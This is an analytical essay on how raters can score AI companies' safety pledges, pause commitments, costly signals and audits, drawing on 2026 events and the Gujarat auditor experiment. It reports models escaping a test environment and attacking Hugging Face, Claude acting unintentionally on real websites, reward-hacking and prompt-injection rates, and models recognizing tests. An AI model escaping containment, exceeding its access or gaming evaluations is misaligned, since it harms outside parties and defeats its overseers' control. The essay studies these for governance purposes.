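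Anthropic's own description suggests that its old pledge was unilateral. The company wrote that its previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Some people doubt that the pledge was ever unilateral. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter conceded that early writing about such policies had discussed escape clauses, but still thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

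OpenAI's change is less drastic. Its April 2025 framework, as the Future of Life Institute summarizes it, lets the company adjust its safeguards in view of the risks that other developers' models already pose. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'. A rater can easily check whether OpenAI acknowledged the change, but the other two conditions are hard to check.

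The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner. One of the Index's seven reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 allows a release once "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, without identifying who that is. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Meta's framework, also from April 2026, lets two executives ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a model. The Index's summary of their options does not include halting development.

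Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI, so readers may want evidence beyond the reviewers' judgment. A scorecard that records a retreat should print the old and new clauses of the pledge side by side.

A rater can also hold these companies to the Seoul commitments, which all four signed and none can rewrite alone. The commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too risky, with no exception for when rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one could set a threshold that counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals already cause. A rater should therefore ask each company whether it considers its current framework consistent with the commitments.

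### Promises that bind only if rivals stop too

Anthropic's argument for its retreat also supports conditional commitments. Some measures do a lot of good if every leading lab takes them, but are expensive and ineffective if only one does. A lab can promise to take such a measure once it is assured that the others will too, and explain what would count as assurance.

The payoffs of the sincere company described earlier show why this helps. It gets 3 if both companies pause, 2 if it races while its rival pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. Let *p* be the chance that its rival pauses.

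| What the sincere company does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pauses whatever the rival does | 3*p* |
| Races whatever the rival does | 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* |
| Pauses only if the rival does | 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* |

Pausing unconditionally is better than racing only if *p* is above one half, while pausing conditionally is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a company that badly distrusts its rivals can therefore sincerely make a conditional promise. However, the calculation assumes that the company can see what its rival is doing, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

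Alaga and Schuett worked through that difficulty in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails its tests, companies would stop training and deploying it and similar models, giving full access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. The developer could warn its rivals directly, announce the result publicly, or tell a third party that passes the warning on. Using a third party might also reduce the competition law problem that arises when rivals agree to hold back products. To check that everyone has stopped, companies could protect whistleblowers or let an outside body read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

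The scheme comes in four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor who tests all their models, or obey a law. In every version, someone has to decide how dangerous a test result must be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open.

Recent calls for a pause are much less specific. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these calls would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody offered to stop first, and the calls did not define what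 would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

With those gaps, a company gives up nothing by making a conditional promise. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can keep racing forever without either breaking its promise. The promises can only have an effect if somebody is able to announce that the condition holds and both companies have agreed to stop when that happens.

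Anthropic's current commitments are more specific. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For AI research, its working test is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two cases:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
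- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their level of safety.

Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, where a company would lose the most by pausing and the danger is probably greatest. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing", so it could keep that pledge without pausing.

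### Scoring a conditional pledge by its terms

A rater can score a conditional pledge by how completely it answers six questions. Each question scores 2 if an outsider could determine whether the term has been met, 1 if the pledge covers the point but leaves room for the company's judgment, and 0 if the pledge omits it. The table scores the 2026 calls for a pause, Anthropic's second commitment, and an imaginary contract based on the single-auditor version of *Coordinated Pausing*.

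| Question | 2026 calls | Anthropic | Auditor contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the pause? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Which rivals must act? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| What has to stop? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Who decides that the condition holds? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| What ends the pause? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who can change the terms? | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total out of 12** | **2** | **6** | **9** |

Anthropic's score of 1 for "who decides" is generous. The company itself judges whether the condition holds, and admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its "best judgment". It earns the point because it must publish reports on its models' risks and, in some cases, ask outside reviewers to comment on them publicly, though the reviewers cannot overrule it.

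The last question matters because Anthropic can also change its policy without anyone else's consent. Its board approves changes after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish them until the day they take effect. Under a contract with an auditor, neither side could change the terms alone.

If a pledge gets 0 for its trigger or for who decides, the rater should treat it as a stated commitment, however high its total, because the company can always say that the time to pause has not come. The 2026 calls fall into this group. The rater should list both the pledge and its total beside the company's score, without adding points for either.

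### Three ways to score a retreat

In a hypothetical example, company X promised a unilateral pause in 2023 and replaced it with a conditional one in 2026. Company Y has had the same conditional pledge since 2023, and company Z has never promised anything. A rater of written policies gives 10 for a unilateral pledge, 6 for a conditional one and 0 for none.

| Company | Current text only | Current text minus a penalty of 8 for retreating | Current text and a separate record |
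|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | −2 | 6; one pledge withdrawn |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 6; none withdrawn |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0; nothing promised |

Scoring only the current text is simple and shows what each company promises today. But it lets a company get the higher score for years, then drop its pledge just before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's unilateral pledge lasted two years and five months. Rivals, recruits and lawmakers may have relied on it during that time, and they could not tell from a score based on the current text that relying on the company's next pledge might be risky.

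The penalty does warn them, but it ranks X below Z, which never bound itself. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral were in Z's position when the Future of Life Institute compiled its Index, with no published safety framework to retreat from. A single number also combines what a company now promises with how far to trust it, and readers may want to judge those separately.

Raters can answer the second question in a separate record, without distorting the answer to the first. Each entry should give the pledge's wording, the date it was made, whether it had fallen due, what replaced it, how much notice the company gave and why it changed its mind. Anthropic's entry would record that the company withdrew a pledge before it fell due, because it judged that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The rater does not have to decide whether that judgment was right, because either way,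 rivals who had counted on the pledge now know that Anthropic may withdraw such promises.

Anthropic's pledge had not yet come due, but many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its commitments, and some went on to call all such commitments worthless, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The record should list breaches and withdrawals separately, because a company that crosses its threshold and keeps training has done something worse than one that announces beforehand that it will no longer stop.

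Companies often revise these documents, so the rater also needs a test for what counts as a retreat. One workable test is whether the old wording required the company to stop in any situation where the new wording does not. Anthropic's February change clearly meets this test. The July change is harder to classify. Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much. It said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and the old wording may never have covered this case. The rater could record the change as a clarification that makes a pause less likely.

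Readers who want a number can estimate the chance that a company will keep its next pledge. If *n* of its pledges have been tested or withdrawn and it kept *k* of them, a standard rough estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives one half for a company with no history, two thirds after one kept pledge and one third after one withdrawal. The estimate is crude with so few pledges, but it puts X below Z only on trustworthiness and doesn't reduce the credit X gets for its present policy.

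#### Whether penalties teach companies to promise less

Any penalty for retreating gives companies a reason to pledge less. Suppose a company gains *C*, in points or public standing, from making a pledge and loses *P* by withdrawing it. If it sees a chance *q* of having to withdraw, it expects *C* − *qP* from pledging and 0 from not pledging, so it pledges only if *q* is below *C*/*P*.

If the penalty equals the gain, every company that is not certain to withdraw still does better by promising. If the penalty is four times the gain, only companies that put their chance of withdrawing below one quarter will promise. The objection is correct that heavy penalties reduce the number of pledges, but the remaining pledges are more reliable. Having fewer but more reliable pledges may be better for coordination, because a company deciding whether to pause needs to know which rivals will stop. Heavy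 penalties would do more harm than good if they led companies to stop publishing their plans altogether, since outsiders would then have little to check.

A rater can cap the penalty for retreating from a pledge at the credit the pledge earned, and give companies without a policy a zero instead of leaving the question out. A company that pledges and then retreats will then never score lower than if it had made no pledge.

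### Which costs tell outsiders something

The penalty makes a pledge one of the four kinds of costly signal in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief counts a statement or action as a costly signal if backing down would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially. The condition for separating sincere companies from insincere ones is different. The signal's cost must be greater than the reward for an insincere company and less than the reward for a sincere one. The last column of the table applies this second condition to CSET's four kinds.

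| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example | Does it burden an insincere company more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it backs down | A public promise to test models | Yes, if others notice and punish the retreat |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities | Not by itself |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Sustained verification of AI systems | Yes, if the checks could reveal what it wants to hide |
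| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Investing in models that people can interpret | Yes, if only a company that uses the work recovers the cost |

The brief also compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The brief, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, took this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. It classed the delay as an installment cost.

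Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times obtained and Futurism quoted. He complained that the brief put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the brief as an academic policy paper. According to a New Yorker report that The Decoder summarized, Altman then tried to get her removed and misrepresented some board members' views to the others. He called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

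The quarrel suggests that a few critical paragraphs can matter a great deal to a company, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison was fair. Anthropic gave up an early lead by holding Claude back, which a company interested only in market share would have been reluctant to do. But outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was restraint rather than ordinary preparation, and the delay did not show how Anthropic would behave later, when it had more to lose.

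### The pauses and refusals of 2026

Companies took several expensive steps in 2026 that a scorecard might reward. For each step, a rater should ask what it cost, whether an insincere company would have done the same, and whether events forced the company to take it.

#### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued after that, but the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI let individual jobs resume only after assessing them, and moved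 safety research to new, more secure systems first.

OpenAI bore real costs, including delays to its most ambitious training and an increase of about 20% in computing overhead during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But an insincere company in OpenAI's position would probably have paused too, at least briefly, because its models had just attacked other businesses and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation. No account mentions an order to stop, so the pause was legally voluntary, though the hack left OpenAI little choice about whether to respond.

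Keeping the largest runs on hold after the two weeks is better evidence, because a company that cared only about appearances could have announced new controls and restarted everything. OpenAI had also determined that its Astra models might have a "critical" level of cyber capability, and its framework calls for halting development at that level until safeguards are in place. A rater can therefore credit OpenAI with following its own policy when that was expensive. The pause also shows that a leading lab in a close race can hold back some of its work for weeks without its rivals' agreement, though not that it could do so for a year.

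Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is true, Anthropic should not lose points for continuing. An indicator should measure whether a company paused when it had cause to, because counting pauses alone would give the company with the most accidents the most chances to score points.

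OpenAI said in November that it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This second pause is somewhat more informative than the first, because fewer companies would stop their most valuable work over an incident that seems to have been much smaller than the July hack. However, OpenAI had promised tighter control only a month earlier, and another escape would have been very embarrassing.

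#### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The report weakened the company's August claim about its guardrails.

The suspension made Anthropic's tests somewhat less realistic and may have limited what it learned about how Claude behaves online, but Anthropic did not have to withdraw a product or stop training. An insincere company would very likely have done the same, because closing the connection sacrificed little and leaving it open risked further trouble with government agencies. A rater can credit the suspension as a sensible repair, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a large loss for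 the sake of safety. Publishing the incidents was probably stronger evidence, at least for any that outsiders would not have discovered.

#### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. No accident or law forced it to refuse, and it could have accepted the terms and kept the revenue and the goodwill of a powerful customer. By contrast, Future of Life Institute reports that xAI, a competitor, has committed to deploying AI for military use "without ideological constraints".

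Of these actions, the refusal comes closest to meeting the separation condition. An insincere company would have had little reason to give up the contract unless it expected to gain more from customers and recruits by refusing than the contract was worth. That is possible, and outsiders cannot measure the expected gain.

The limit that the refusal protected was also narrow. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A rater could credit the refusal under an indicator on military use, but the refusal is not evidence that Anthropic would stop training at a danger threshold if a careless rival were close behind, a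 promise the company withdrew in February.

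## Establishing what a company did

Outsiders know about OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's suspension of live internet access mostly because the two companies announced them. A rater who gives credit for such steps is trusting the company's own account. This problem affects the whole AI Safety Index. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, writes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

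A rater needs to trust a company less when the evidence is harder for the company to control. The table lists six kinds of evidence, starting with the kind companies control most.

| Evidence | What the company controls | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own documents | What to publish and how to word it | What the company promised and which failures it admits | Whether its favorable claims are true |
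| Survey answers | Whether to answer and how | Facts that nobody had published | Whether the answers are true, and everything about companies that don't reply |
| Outside tests of released models | Which models to release | How a product behaves under test | How the company makes decisions and what its unreleased models do |
| Journalism and insiders | Little, apart from confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal | Particular events that the company kept quiet | How common such events are |
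| Audits with internal access | The terms of the contract | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Anything outside the audit's scope, and often deliberate deception |
| Evidence compelled by law | Little, unless it breaks the law | What documents and sworn testimony reveal | Much of it stays secret unless a case reaches court |

Where an audit ranks in this order depends on its contract. The company has to agree to the audit and usually pays for it, so a weak contract can leave the auditor with little more than survey answers. A strong contract lets the auditor decide what to examine and what to conclude.

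### Company documents and surveys

A company's documents are good evidence of what it promised and of anything it admits against its own interest. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote in a risk report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" level of danger in cybersecurity, but would treat it that way because it could not rule this out. The classification triggered extra safeguards, so a rater can reasonably believe it, although calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. An assurance that the safeguards work well deserves less trust, because every company would like to give one.

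Companies also choose what not to disclose. The Future of Life Institute could not rate how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely report it.

The institute tries to fill some of these gaps with a survey. On 20 April 2026 it emailed the nine companies in its Index 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release and models that only staff use. Two questions ask about each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. This was the first time since the Index's first edition that xAI had not answered.

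A survey answer is still only the company's word, but dodging a direct question is more noticeable than leaving something out of a blog post. If a rater asks, "Did any outside tester get less time than you had agreed?", a company that gave less time has to admit it, decline to answer, or make a false statement that a later leak could expose.

### When a company does not answer

Suppose a scorecard has ten indicators. An open company publishes evidence on all ten, showing six passes and four fails. A quiet company publishes evidence on only five, showing four passes and one fail. The quiet company's score depends heavily on how the rater treats the other five.

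| Treatment of silence | Open company | Quiet company |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | 60% | 40% |
| Leave it out of the total | 60% | 80% |
| Give a range from worst to best case | 60% | 40–90% |

Leaving unanswered questions out of the total is the worst option here, because it rewards companies for withholding information. The quiet company could raise its score from 80% to 100% by hiding the one failure it admitted.

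If raters count silence as a fail, companies that keep a standard have a reason to prove it, because they lose a point otherwise, and companies that fail gain nothing by hiding it. Readers can then suspect that most of the silent companies do not keep the standard. The White House study treated silence this way, as does Integrum ESG (2025), which rates companies on environmental, social and governance risks and gives a zero when a company does not acknowledge a risk. But a zero can be wrong. A company may have excellent protection for its model weights and a good reason not to describe it, or a small company may lack the staff to answer every rater's questions.

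Another corporate rater, Clarity AI, uses machine learning to estimate missing figures from more than 300 features of a company. This might suit an investor who needs a best guess, but it is a poor way to judge whether a company keeps a coordination standard, because the estimate mostly reflects how similar companies behave. Judging that requires knowing whether the company is an exception, and a company that behaves worse than its peers would gain by withholding its figures.

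The range requires no assumptions about the missing answers, but it may be too wide to be useful, as in the example, where it is impossible to tell which company did better.

A reasonable compromise is to count silence as a fail only if the rater asked the company directly and gave it time to reply, and to print the range of possible scores beside the score itself. Readers could then see that the quiet company's 40% might be as high as 90%. The scorecard should also distinguish "not shown" from "shown to fail". A company that genuinely needs secrecy could show its evidence to an independent expert, who would publicly confirm only whether it passed.

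The Index already gives companies a small reason to answer its survey, since completing it is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. That credit should stay small, because a company can earn it even if its answers reveal serious problems or almost nothing.

### Tests of released models

Anyone who can use a released model can test it without its developer's help. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The benchmarks cover hazards such as manipulative design, wasteful use of computing and ideological bias. iAfrica gives results for two of them: reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model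 processes.

| Hazard | Some of the lowest rates | Some of the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, across 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

The large differences are informative because these companies all say they take safety seriously. Small differences mean less because each of the 25 scenarios accounts for 4 percentage points, so behavior in a single scenario could explain the gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. Google has models near both ends of the table, which suggests that a rater should score individual models before drawing conclusions about a company.

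Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does business with companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the labs that use its services, and notes that Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. When it raised $40 million in May, Gray Swan (2026) announced that labs had built its benchmarks into their pre-release testing. It is also publishing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia.

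None of this shows that the results are biased. Models from Google, xAI and Nvidia did badly on at least one test despite these ties. Still, a rater should look for confirmation from a tester without such ties. One possible source is the nonprofit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported an even wider gap between models in their safeguards against misuse.

Good results from an independent tester are better evidence of a model's behavior than the developer's own report, but they cover only its behavior during tests, and some models can recognize when they are being tested. The results also say little about the company's conduct. For example, a low rate of reward hacking doesn't show whether the company let outsiders test the model before release, reported its incidents, or would pause if a model reached a danger threshold.

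#### Models that never leave the company

Gray Swan can test only the models it can access. It can use a released model through the developer's paid service or a copy of the weights, but it has no access to a model that only the developer's staff use, so that model never appears on the tracker. A company could therefore have a perfect record on public tests while keeping its most dangerous model for internal use.

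Trackers that test only released products leave a serious gap in checking a pause, because a company has to stop training long before there is a product to test. Internal models can also do harm without a release. During OpenAI's own testing, its models attacked Hugging Face, and these trackers would not have covered that test. For internal models, a rater has to rely on the company's word, insiders, auditors or the law.

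### Journalists and insiders

Journalists and former employees can reveal what a company would leave out of its survey answers. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, is a well-placed witness because he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. In his account of why he left, which thezvi quotes, Robinson says he thinks the leading companies are not nearly careful enough. He also says that in three and a half years, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience making airplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

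A rater should treat these two statements differently. The first is an informed opinion about a company's culture, which is hard to capture with any indicator. The second is a claim about hiring that the rater could check against staff records or ask OpenAI about. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI responded that he agreed with Robinson's central criticism, that AI has not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. His agreement makes the criticism more credible because he was still at the company and had little to gain by conceding it.

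An insider sees only part of a company and may have a grievance. A rater can reduce the risk of error by counting a specific allegation only if a document or a second witness supports it, or if the company had a chance to deny it and did not.

A lack of leaks should never count as a pass. A company may have no scandals because it behaves well, because its staff are loyal, or because they are afraid to speak. In its July Index, the Future of Life Institute criticized Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contractual promise not to criticize the company. Strict agreements like this can make a company look better than a rival whose employees speak freely.

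### How an audit would run

An auditor can look inside a company without waiting for something to go wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, gives the most detailed plan for such audits. To see how the plan would apply to a coordination standard, suppose several companies have agreed that if one of their models crosses a danger threshold, they will all stop training similar models. A test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, and an auditor has to find out whether one of the companies stopped.

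The auditor first agrees on a scope with the company. The scope should cover all of the company's training, because a pause on one project means little if the same work continues under another name. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company from one model, and want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

The auditor would need to see training logs and records of decisions, interview staff, and get an account of what the company's chips were doing during the pause. To protect trade secrets, the auditor could work at the company's offices or on devices that the company monitors. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say that the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

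The auditor then compares the evidence with a standard. Frontier AI has no detailed auditing criteria that everyone accepts, so auditors currently have to combine laws, industry practice and the company's own policies. In the example, the agreement could supply the standard, but only if it defines which models count as similar.

The auditor's opinion should give a conclusion, the reasoning behind it, any reservations, and how much confidence the evidence supports. The company can correct factual errors before publication, and its objections go on the record. The opinion should lapse when the facts behind it change, because a finding that the company had stopped in March would not show that it was still stopped in May.

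Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board receive the full report and that the company publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The summary is enough for a rater if it gives the audit's scope and conclusion and lists any access the company refused.

#### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

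| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; logs, internal records, interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Carelessness; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
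| 3. High | Years; all models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

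In January 2026, the first level was the highest anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon.

A second-level audit could probably establish whether a company gave testers the access it had promised, because the auditor could read the records and interview the people involved. It could not show whether a company had paused, because a company that wanted to cheat would hide the training run, and an auditor at that level would assume no such run existed. A rival deciding whether to keep its own pause needs at least a third-level audit. Until such audits exist, a rater should describe a pause as "announced" or "partly checked", not as "verified".

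A scorecard can pass a company on an indicator only if an independent auditor has confirmed a particular fact at a particular level, rather than whenever the company "has had an audit".

#### The conditions evaluators work under now

Current practice often falls short of even the first level. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio published these details because it follows AEF-1, and they let a rater see how limited the test was.

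Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said evaluators are rushed because the companies have "all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains too much may not get access to the next model.

Giving evaluators longer and deeper access can itself create conflicts of interest. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

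Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that payment never depend on the result, and that auditors disclose their other ties. In other industries, getting 10% or 15% of income from a single client is a common warning sign for an auditor. AI auditors might struggle to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers. The paper also calls for new ways of paying auditors, because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client even if the fee is fixed.

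### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a company no longer controls its auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions.

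Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid them. Some audits sold for less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors were inventing at least some of the numbers.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

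- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning. They called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came at least partly from the auditors' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

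The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests why back-checks need a penalty. Suppose an auditor benefits from a false report and a back-check always exposes it. With a 20% chance of a back-check, the auditor still gains on average by lying unless the harm from exposure is more than five times the benefit. Losing a certificate or a large share of future work could easily do that much harm, but mild embarrassment probably would not.

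In a second experiment, described in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers roughly doubled government inspections of some plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from punishment. More visits by AI evaluators may likewise change little if their findings have no consequences.

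#### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, for which there are legal limits and standard instruments, so a second team could repeat a reading at the same chimney a couple of weeks later. The quality of an AI company's monitoring is much harder to measure, and two competent, honest auditors could disagree about it. There are also far fewer AI developers and qualified auditors, so random assignment would draw on a smaller pool of auditors with more conflicts of interest.

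The parts of the reform could still work. The labs could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for auditors, modeled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The oversight body could have a second auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

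The September White House accord has none of these features. If a company picked and paid its own auditor, a rater should give the audit less weight, especially if the auditor concludes that the company only just met the standard. But the rater should not assume that the audit is false. Even in Gujarat's old system, most readings were not false reports of compliance.

### Evidence that the law compels

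A company can decline a survey or refuse to hire an auditor, but it cannot lawfully ignore a valid legal demand. Some laws also make a company's own safety framework binding. Stelling and colleagues noted that new legislation increasingly incorporates these frameworks into its reporting requirements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains very large models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety assessments. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what it must tell the state:

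- It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It must send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

The second duty gives the state some information about models that public tests never cover. But the companies write the summaries, so the state needs a way to check them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the logic of the law is that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. The report also argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

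SB 53 has influenced other states. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take a similar approach, and the Future of Life Institute now shows its reviewers the relevant provisions of all three laws. Raters can use such laws to distinguish what a company had to do from what it chose to do. Compliance is good, but it is little evidence of what a company would do voluntarily. Going beyond the law is better evidence of its intentions.

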